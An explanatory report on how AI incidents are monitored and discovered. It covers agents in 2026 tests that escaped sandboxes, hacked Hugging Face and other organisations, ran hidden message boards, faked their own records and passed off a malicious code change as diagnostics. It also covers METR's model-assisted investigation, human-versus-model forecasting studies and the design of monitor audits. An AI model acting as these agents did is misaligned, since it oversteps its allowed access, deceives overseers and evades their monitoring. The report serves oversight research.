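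Pistillo and colleagues also warn about sudden surges in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take almost two years. This is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic's filters already handle 20 times that many flags every week, and people wouldn't need to read thousands of flags about one incident separately. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also move more staff to reviewing, but they doubt that this would be enough in a severe incident. The delay between noticing a problem and stopping it often matters more. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

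Others doubt that the monitoring would catch a serious problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and that Anthropic didn't notice until it searched its old records. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar makes the same criticism. More human reviewers might not have helped, because people who review flags don't see problems that were never flagged.

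There are too many transcripts for people to read them all, but that doesn't mean 50 a week is the right number. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 flags would take more than 400 full-time staff, a lot for a company of Anthropic's size. Reading 1,000 would take about four. Whether those four would be worth hiring depends on how often the filter discards a real incident that a person would have recognised, and neither company has published that rate. Anthropic could estimate it by having people read a few hundred of the flags its filter rejects.

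## How the AI incidents of 2026 were discovered

A developer's monitoring figures leave out incidents its monitors missed, but some of these were discovered in other ways during 2026. The best documented case began at OpenAI, where agents were taking a test of their ability to break into software. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

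The table shows when this and other cases began and how they came to light. The dates for OpenAI's own systems come from the technical report it published in August. The dates for the German wiki come from a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company noticed the break-in. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's cases back to April.

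| What happened | Began | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breached three organisations during Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic searched its old test records in late July | About 3 months |
| OpenAI agents left each other messages on an internal software server | 12 May | OpenAI staff saw an agent doing it around 26 May | 2 weeks |
| OpenAI agents posted on a dormant German wiki | 24 May | A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam | 9 days |
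| OpenAI agents used at least ten other public websites | May to July | Outside researchers searched the web in September | 2 to 4 months |
| OpenAI agents got into an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | About 2 months |
| OpenAI agents gained administrator rights on the software server | 26 June | A security monitor detected network scanning on 27 June, and staff found the takeover on 5 July | 1 day to the first signal, 9 to discovery |
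| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring connected several odd signals by 13 July | 2 days at most |
| OpenAI agents took over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | 19 July | A security monitor detected unusual account activity | Same day |
| An agent misbehaved in an OpenAI run disclosed in September | September | A monitor flagged it | 15 minutes |

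Other developers had similar incidents. Pistillo and colleagues list a September report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, Meta's admission that its AI had hacked another company, and an October review in which Anthropic looked at its internal use of agents as well as its tests.

### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. Its staff saw the improvised message board more than six weeks earlier. On 27 June, responders traced the network scanning to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents crashed the server, responders found the administrator takeover. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board running the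 next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's importance at the time.

The monitor raised an alert, but people judged it unimportant, so a more sensitive monitor would not have solved this problem. The failure came at the last step in the chain described in the previous section, where a reviewer has to recognise the incident. The responders' mistake may have been understandable. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, and stopping a test for each one might have meant stopping many tests unnecessarily.

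OpenAI later took the automated reviewer from its commercial products, which had not been switched on during the tests, and ran it on records of the incident. It reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is encouraging evidence of the reviewer's sensitivity, but it doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms, because OpenAI already knew that these records were bad. It also doesn't show that anyone would have acted on the flags.

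### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face knew by 13 July that its systems had been broken into. It could see that AI agents were responsible but couldn't tell who or which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know that they contained an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data were safe.

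On 19 July, a monitor alerted OpenAI to the attack on its own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in at Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this exchange. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began.

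Automated monitoring started both investigations, but neither company's monitor could have connected them, because each had access to only half the evidence. People at one company connected them by contacting the other, although two companies could also arrange to compare stolen credentials automatically.

### Searching the web for traces

The moderator of the German wiki had even less information. He or she could see and delete unwanted posts, but had no way of knowing that they came from an AI company's test. The agents made about 13,000 edits from 16 June to 22 June, when they stopped.

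Around the beginning of September, four researchers published *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an account of what the posts contained. They wrote that they worked only from the posts, because only OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, and acknowledged that this left gaps in their understanding of what the agents had done.

OpenAI may have known about the wiki for some of that time. Willison presumes that the edits stopped because OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, the company knew in June, and the later delay was in telling the public. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's statement on the wiki did not say when the company had learned of the posts. The company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

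Once the posts were public, others used them to look for more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the odd names the OpenAI agents had given themselves and the phrases they reused. Within a few hours of the first news report, he was sharing sites that were not in the report.

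People found the first example and noticed what was distinctive about it, and a machine then searched far more pages than they could have read. This is a sensible way to divide the work. The agent in the Foundation Model Transparency Index was also good at this kind of search.

Estimates of how many sites the agents used vary. Wiedermann-Möller's volunteer group counted at least 14. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, identified 18 that nobody had disclosed. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman, Reuters, 2026) puts the number at more than ten, based on six separate groups of investigators. These lists probably overlap, so we can't add them together.

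Some of the matches may also be wrong. Investigators linked sites by identical strings of data, usernames, similar messages and, in some cases, internet addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. An identical long string is strong evidence, but an Azure address is weak evidence by itself because many other customers use Azure.

The research organisation Transluce found early agent activity, including attempted hacking, in another public source, the website urlquery.net, which people use to check whether web addresses are dangerous.

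### How METR divided the reading

Outsiders who rely on public traces can't see the agents' reasoning. OpenAI gave much more access to the three investigators mentioned in the previous section, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their six days at OpenAI in late July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

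Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the average was two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to finish them. The investigators therefore had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000.

The investigators first chose twelve kinds of behaviour to look for, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or trying to warn people. For each one, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript and listed the most relevant entries, with an explanation and a rating from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked up the context and wrote a report. The investigators read these reports, many of the messages and selected parts of transcripts. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

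This turned up things that three people could never have found by reading the transcripts themselves. Of the about 700 agents that took part in the attack, between three and six briefly considered alerting a human, but none did. The agents doing the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages about the transcripts, which was still more than the investigators could absorb. For three of the twelve searches, the investigators had no time to read and use much of what these agents had written.

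Hugging Face used a similar method on a smaller scale. Its analysis agents reconstructed the events from more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers in hours, and the company says such work usually takes days. It first tried leading commercial models. The records contained real attack code, so the models' safety filters blocked the requests, and the company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model running on its own computers. METR's investigators had trouble with the same kind of filter until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without it. A company that plans to investigate incidents with a language model should check in advance that safety filters won't block the evidence.

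### How METR checked the results

The most valuable check tested whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for known signs of the intrusion. The investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and had an agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

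OpenAI then gave METR 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR already had some of them. Using the larger collection, the agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and found the likely author of six more. METR concludes that the agents in these transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. Because the agent found no author for the remaining message, the sample supports a figure of at least 95% (at the 95% confidence level), but not much more.

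The random sample revealed how much was missing from the first set because nobody had chosen its messages for looking suspicious. The investigators could not have learned this from the first set alone, however carefully they read it.

The investigators could also check some results against known answers. The transcripts didn't record the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent had looked up the time. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and predicted each. The median error was 12 seconds, but the known times tended to be close together, which made them easy to predict. Where they were sparse, one estimate was off by about nine hours.

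Checking the agents' written summaries was harder. The investigators compared some with the original records, but short extracts made little sense without a lot of context. One agent left a lot of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed agents that had faked parts of their own records, so the investigators searched specifically for faked records and identified 96 transcripts. The second search still missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had started the message board.

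Asking a second agent to review a case didn't always help. In one case, an OpenAI agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as routine diagnostics. The first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

Both analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. Two copies of one model are likely to share this bias, so a different company's model might have been a better second reviewer. A person would certainly have been better, if there had been time.

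METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes. The investigators learned far more with the agents than they could have without them, which is augmentation. They also corrected errors that would have survived if the agents had worked alone. Complementarity is therefore likely, but nobody scored the final report or the agents' unedited work against a known set of facts. Doing so may not have been possible, because the investigation was itself the best available account of what had happened.

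### Which signals came from where

People outside the developers noticed effects on things they maintained or could see, such as unwanted posts on a wiki or strange messages on public websites. Outside discoveries were not always human ones, since Hugging Face, also an outsider, relied on a language model to pick out the important signals from its security data.

Automated systems picked up signals that people wouldn't normally look at, including network scanning and unusual account activity. According to the technology site Techlore, two of the three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests didn't know until Anthropic told them, so a system that depended on victims' complaints would have missed those two breaches.

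Monitors had the shortest delays in the table, but the table lists an incident under a monitor only if the monitor caught it. Incidents that monitors missed are listed under whoever found them, usually much later. The moderator's nine days and the researchers' three months are how long it took to find incidents that the monitors had missed, or that OpenAI had found and not announced, so the table doesn't show that people are slower than monitors at detecting the same incidents.

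### What the list leaves out

Any list of incidents omits those not yet discovered, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 incidents happened in June, and 40 are discovered within a week, 30 after two months and 30 after a year. Someone compiling a list in October would find 70 incidents and conclude that 57% are discovered within a week, when the true figure is 40%.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic searched its old records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and volunteers searched the web because researchers had published the wiki posts. The cluster of cases that became public between July and October may therefore reflect more searching as much as more misconduct. Yoon considers it "almost certain" that there is more to find.

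Most of the detailed evidence comes from the companies whose agents were responsible. OpenAI decided when it had received a meaningful warning, and Anthropic decided which of its old records to search. To their credit, both chose to publish embarrassing findings, but outsiders can't check what they left out.

OpenAI set limits even on METR's investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week, so it excluded the message boards that agents had used in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was also out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators received free use of the model but no other compensation. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future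 affected some of their drafting and editing decisions.

METR has called for independent investigations with a wider scope. The Decoder reports that these would also examine whether a developer's training had encouraged the behaviour and whether its planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

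## Forecasting studies of experts, models and their combinations

Forecasts cannot be scored until the outcome is known, so researchers mostly compare people and models on questions that will have a definite answer within weeks or months, usually about politics, economics and other news. Models have improved at these questions very quickly. There is much less evidence about combining models with people, and even less about forecasts of AI risk.

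### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*:

(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, and he didn't.

| | Probability that he would | Brier score |
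|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 78% | (0.78 − 0)² = 0.61 |
| AI forecasting programs ("bots") | 20% | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Metaculus thinks the professionals gave too much weight to Musk's attendance in the two previous years and to his association with Trump. The average of the two forecasts, 49%, would have scored 0.24, which is better than the professionals but worse than the bots, so combining them would have produced augmentation without complementarity.

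One question provides almost no evidence of who forecasts better, and even 50 may not be enough. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster whose forecasts contain a lot of random noise beats a perfect forecaster 24% of the time in a 50-question contest.

A language model trained after the Super Bowl could answer the Musk question correctly from its training data. A fair test therefore needs questions that resolve after the model's training data end, and the model must not be able to look up the answers online. The safest method is to ask before anyone knows the answer, as Metaculus (2026) does in its FutureEval benchmark. The disadvantage is that by the time a question about next year resolves, the developer has probably replaced the model.

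Bot makers also practise on old questions, giving a bot only the information available before the event. People can't do this, because they can't forget what happened. The method works only if the underlying model's training data also end before the event.

### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding forecasting record. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its "market" questions from prediction markets and uses software to generate its "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices.

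In the first comparison, in 2024, human experts clearly outperformed the best language model on 200 questions. By October 2025, *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.081 and GPT-4.5's was 0.101. In May 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions. Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions.

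The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a human lead at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real human lead over those systems is still quite plausible.

Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, finds that the superforecasters' score is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two types of question have equal weight overall, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

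Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many questions favour whoever has the most data, and that because new systems are tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but both points are reasonable.

The adjustment could also be unfair to AI. It measures the difficulty of a market question by how wrong the market price was. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI users are entering prediction markets in large numbers. If they have made prices more accurate, today's systems face a harder standard than the superforecasters did in 2024. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should resolve much of this uncertainty.

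Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions. It takes ten professionals and the ten bots that did best on other questions, and combines each group's forecasts, usually by taking the median. The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

using the probability each team gave to what actually happened. On the Musk question, the bots gave 80% to his staying away and the professionals 22%, which would be a score of +129. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) gives the averages for five seasons. The last column converts them into the bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, compared with the professionals'.

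| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' probability for the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1% lower |

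The two teams shared 122 questions in late 2024, according to Metaculus, and 100 in early 2025, according to Wilson and Bash. The last two rows are based on 93 and 99 questions.

The first four seasons show no clear trend. The bots' scores fell in 2025, but the intervals overlap, and Metaculus had just added numerical and multiple-choice questions. The improvement between the last two rows of the table is much too large to be due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its professionals by mid-2027. By the end of that spring season, the two teams' scores were already too close to show which team was better.

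In 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but Metaculus found that the bots' wins tended to be bigger, so the average gap was close to zero.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

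This is weaker evidence than the professionals' comparison. The article gives neither the margin nor the number of questions, and the entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compared such contests to exhibition matches. It was written before the final result by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen. The Cup also covers only four months, so it can't show who is better at forecasting several years ahead.

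### Newer models and more resolved questions

A forecaster's record can look better because the forecasts improved or because more answers came in, and it is easy to confuse the two.

More resolved questions make a score more precise but don't improve anyone's forecasting. The 2026 interval in the table implies that the professionals and bots would need about 800 shared questions, rather than 99, to typically distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from chance.

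Resolved questions can also improve forecasts, because they show forecasters and bot developers where they went wrong. In a survey after the second season of 2025, Metaculus found that successful bot makers reviewed their bots' reasoning on past questions and changed the instructions.

Switching to a new model can improve a forecasting bot immediately. Metaculus tested this by running 65 simple bots, generally with the same instructions but different language models. In spring 2026, the GPT-5.1 bot scored highest among them, and all eight models that Metaculus ran at two levels of reasoning effort did better at the higher level. But the best of these bots fell from 2nd out of 96 in mid-2025 to 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Other bot makers could use new models too, so their gains over the simple bots probably came from better ways of searching for information and combining forecasts.

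### Do people and models forecast better together?

These tournaments mostly put people and models on opposite sides. The studies that combine them have usually asked whether the combination beats people alone.

The largest early test was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran in the late 2010s. In one system, SAGE, 1,085 people forecast 398 real questions over eight months with help from statistical models. The hybrid system was more accurate than a comparison group of people without machine forecasts, an example of augmentation that predates modern language models.

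In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult a language model while forecasting were about a quarter more accurate than people who had a much weaker model. An assistant deliberately made overconfident helped about as much as one given good forecasting instructions, so the benefit may have come more from discussing the question than from the model's numbers. Again, the main result doesn't show whether people and the model together forecast better than the better of the two alone.

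Schoenegger and colleagues compared a crowd of twelve language models with a crowd of human forecasters on about 30 questions and found similar accuracy. Showing two of the models the human crowd's median forecast made their forecasts more accurate, but averaging the human and model forecasts worked better. To show complementarity, the average would also have to beat the human crowd alone, and 30 questions are too few to establish a small gain.

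Byun and Wilder tested their theory, described earlier, on expert forecasts for 181 ForecastBench questions and on predictions about the results of 43 social-science experiments. They used known outcomes to recalibrate the human forecasts, correcting statistically for errors such as overconfidence, and then cautiously added the model's forecasts. The table gives the mean squared errors, which for yes-or-no questions are Brier scores.

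| | ForecastBench | Social-science experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
| People's original forecasts | 0.514 | 0.0104 |
| Model's original forecasts | 0.451 | 0.0285 |
| People's forecasts, recalibrated | 0.154 | 0.00524 |
| Recalibrated people with the model | 0.154 | 0.00510 |
| Correlation of human and model errors | 0.963 | 0.216 |

Adding the model did not reduce the error on ForecastBench, but it reduced the error by about 3% on the experiments, where errors were much less correlated. Byun and Wilder compare the combination with recalibrated human predictions but don't recalibrate the model's predictions in the same way, so the results don't show whether the combination would beat the more accurate of the two.

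Recalibration helped far more than the model did, which would matter to any organisation with a record of its experts' past forecasts. But the ForecastBench figures are strange. A score of 0.514 is about twice the error of always forecasting 50%, and superforecasters scored 0.081 on the benchmark's leaderboard. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an "unreasonable prediction" in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its error fell by half, to 0.216. Some forecasts may have been matched with the wrong outcomes, but the paper doesn't explain the figures, so they are weak evidence about people or GPT-5.

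Even if the data were sound, the correlation of 0.963 wouldn't show that people and the model reason alike. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve yes, and each forecasts around 50%, with independent random variation of about 10 points. Both will be too low by about 50 points when the answer is yes and too high by about as much when it is no, so their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts vary independently. A high correlation on yes-or-no questions does suggest that averaging will change the score very little.

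Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors differ more from people's by changing its instructions. Of twelve pairings of instructions and data, only the contrarian instruction on the social-science experiments produced a negative correlation between the model's errors and people's. It made the model less accurate but produced the best human-model combination in the study, with an error about 6% below that of recalibrated people. This fits the theory's prediction that the most accurate model isn't always the one that improves the combination most.

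The last test used past outcomes to choose how much weight to give people and the model. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights learned from other topics produced about six times the error of weights learned from that topic. For some topics, weights learned from other topics did as well or better. Weights learned from election forecasts may therefore not work for AI incidents.

The Metaculus results also suggest that combining people and bots may help less than it did in 2025. The interval around the average score narrowed by more than half between the last two seasons, with about the same number of questions. Unless the questions changed a great deal, the two teams' forecasts have become more alike, and averaging helps less when forecasts differ less.

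Adding a second bot is also a cheap alternative to adding a person. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding still weaker bots eventually made the team worse. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while an AI's costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company would therefore want to know whether adding an expert improves a small team of bots, but Metaculus hasn't scored the professionals and the bot team combined.

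Yann Riviere of the AI forecasting company Mantic says he treats its AI as another professional who helps him improve his predictions. He thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting several years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

### Forecasts about AI itself

Experts have forecast AI progress poorly on some important questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI experts to forecast future progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. An AI did so in July 2025, so their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84 respectively.

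The institute later checked the forecasts on four questions about AI benchmarks, including this one. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6%. The experts did better, but both groups underestimated progress, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Four related questions are a small test, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Still, these results are a reason not to treat expert opinion as the correct answer when judging a model's forecasts.

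Nobody can now find out fairly whether today's models would have done better on those questions, because their training data may include the answers.

Some researchers have begun to use language models to estimate AI risk itself. In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. The estimates came from human experts, who revised their answers over several rounds, and from language models instructed to act as experts. Both used an AI system's scores on tests of hacking ability to estimate how it would affect real attacks.

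Language models can produce far more of these estimates than experts have time for. As with incident classifications, though, agreement with experts can hide a shared error. Suppose expected damage is the product of the four quantities, and the experts and the model both estimate each one at half its true value. They would agree perfectly, but their damage estimate would be one-sixteenth of the true figure. Shared errors are especially likely here because the model's training data may include experts' published risk estimates.

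Outcomes would normally reveal the mistake eventually, but not for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 1% chance each year and another gives it 5%. After a year without the disaster, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, which both look excellent. Ten years without the disaster would have a 90% chance if the first forecaster were right and a 60% chance if the second were, so a decade of waiting would barely distinguish between them, even though their estimates differ fivefold.

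Some parts of a risk model can be checked within months, such as the number of attack attempts and the success rate in controlled tests. Researchers could score forecasts of these from experts, from language models and from averages of the two. Good scores would make the overall risk estimate more credible, but they wouldn't show that the risk model includes every route to disaster or multiplies its parts correctly.

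Companies and governments also need to know how a decision would change the risk, for example whether delaying a release would prevent incidents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. About a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to the blog's author thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

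A new language model may be better at conditional questions, and it may also give a very different estimate of the probability of a rare disaster. If its estimate is twice the old model's, a company can't tell whether it is more accurate, because there is no new outcome to check the estimates against.

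## How to test complementarity in an incident-monitoring programme

A company can test whether its reviewers and monitor do better together than either does alone, whereas nobody can score a forecast of a disaster that has never happened. The company has the transcripts, can run the monitor on any of them cheaply, and decides which reviewers read which ones. The hardest part is finding incidents that nobody noticed.

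### Putting a price on mistakes

The company should first decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed incident. That number determined which arrangement was best in the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 incidents, so managers who choose it after seeing the results can often make the arrangement they prefer come out best.

Suppose they decide that one missed incident is as bad as 100 false alarms. The monitor alone missed 10 incidents and raised 5,000 false alarms, which is equivalent to 10 × 100 + 5,000 = 6,000 false alarms. When the monitor and a reviewer both had to flag a transcript, they missed 28 incidents and raised 100 false alarms, which is equivalent to 2,900. The total for reviewers alone would be 22,000. With this weighting, the pair shows complementarity, because its total is 3,100 lower than that of the monitor, the better of the two alone.

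That gain still has to pay for the reviewers' time. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting it:

net gain = min{L(human), L(machine)} − L(pair) − λ × (cost of working together),

where λ is the smallest improvement that the organisation would accept per unit of cost. In the example, reviewers read 5,090 transcripts, which takes about 850 hours at ten minutes each. If each false alarm pauses an agent for no reason and wastes an hour, the pair saves 3,100 hours and spends 850. If a false alarm wastes only ten minutes, the pair saves about 520 hours, and the company would be better off with the monitor alone.

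Ferrario and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forensic laboratory, where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually reach the same conclusion. Combining their results slightly improves accuracy, but the examiner has to document every extra check for the court, and a backlog of cases builds up.

### Recording the first answer

For every test case, the company needs to record the true answer, the reviewer's unaided verdict, the monitor's output and the final decision. Campagner and colleagues sort cases into eight patterns by whether the reviewer, the monitor and the final decision were each right or wrong. If the company keeps only the final decisions, it can't distinguish a reviewer who copied the monitor from one who reached the same verdict independently.

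The reviewer has to record her answer before she sees the monitor's. The test queue also has to include unflagged transcripts, because if it held only flagged ones, she would already know the monitor's answer.

Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the monitor's verdict may change how they behave, because people tend to defend an answer they have written down. If reviewers normally see the verdict straight away, the test does not measure their usual way of working. The company can address this by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups that judge the same transcripts, one recording a judgement first and the other working as usual.

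People other than the reviewers have to establish the true answers. Preferably, they can check backup logs and question the engineers involved, and don't know what the reviewers or the monitor decided.

### Three arms on the same cases

The company can then compare reviewers alone, the monitor alone and the two together on the same transcripts. Reviewers should have the same time per transcript with and without the monitor. If they spend fifteen minutes on a transcript with the monitor and ten without it, the extra five minutes might explain the whole improvement.

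The monitor alone uses no reviewer time, so the company should also consider what else the reviewers' wages could buy. It could add a fourth arm that replaces the reviewers with a second monitor from a different developer. In the monitor-only arm, the company should also adjust the cut-off until the monitor raises as many false alarms as the combination.

A company should test ordinary reviewers and domain experts, such as engineers, as separate groups. If an engineer costs three times as much as an ordinary reviewer, a fair test compares one engineer with the majority vote of three reviewers. The company should also give some ordinary reviewers the same access to logs as the engineers. Otherwise, if the engineers do better, it can't tell whether the reason is their skill or their access.

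The company should choose the monitor's cut-off, its instructions and any routing rule on one set of cases, then freeze them and measure the results on another, as Xu and colleagues did. All transcripts of one event should go into the same set. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, shared a message board, so their transcripts have a lot in common. If those transcripts were split between the sets, the test would partly measure how well the monitor detects an event already used to tune it.

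A test set has to contain a much higher proportion of incidents than the real stream, or the test would take years. The company can still measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate on this set, then use them to calculate precision at its real base rate. But people miss a larger share of incidents when incidents are rare, so some of the test cases should go into the reviewers' normal queue.

### Random audits

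Ordinary monitoring records can't supply these test cases by themselves, because people check only what the monitor flags. The simplest remedy is to have people also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

Suppose they read 3,000 and find no incidents. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would still find none about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

If an audit of 3,000 unflagged transcripts finds no incidents, the rate of missed incidents could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. (When an audit finds none, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of transcripts read.) In a stream of a million transcripts, that rate would mean about 1,000 missed incidents. If the monitor had flagged 90 incidents, its sensitivity could be as low as 8%.

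The result is even weaker if the auditors also miss incidents. If they recognise 70% of the incidents they read and find none in 3,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700.

In the earlier example, the monitor missed 10 incidents among roughly 995,000 unflagged transcripts, or about 1 in 100,000. To show that the rate was no higher than that, people would have to read 300,000 transcripts without finding an incident. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 24 years of full-time work. Random audits can therefore reveal that a monitor is failing badly, but they can't confirm that it works well.

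Auditors are more likely to find missed incidents if they read more of the transcripts where misses are likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts scored just below the cut-off, and they include half of the 10 missed incidents. If people read 2,000 of those and 1,000 of the other unflagged transcripts, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one missed incident. Each one they find in the first group represents about ten in that group, because they read a tenth of it. If they drew all 3,000 at random, they would have about a 3% chance of finding any. But the company learns less about the transcripts that scored well below the cut-off, because people have read only 1,000 of them.

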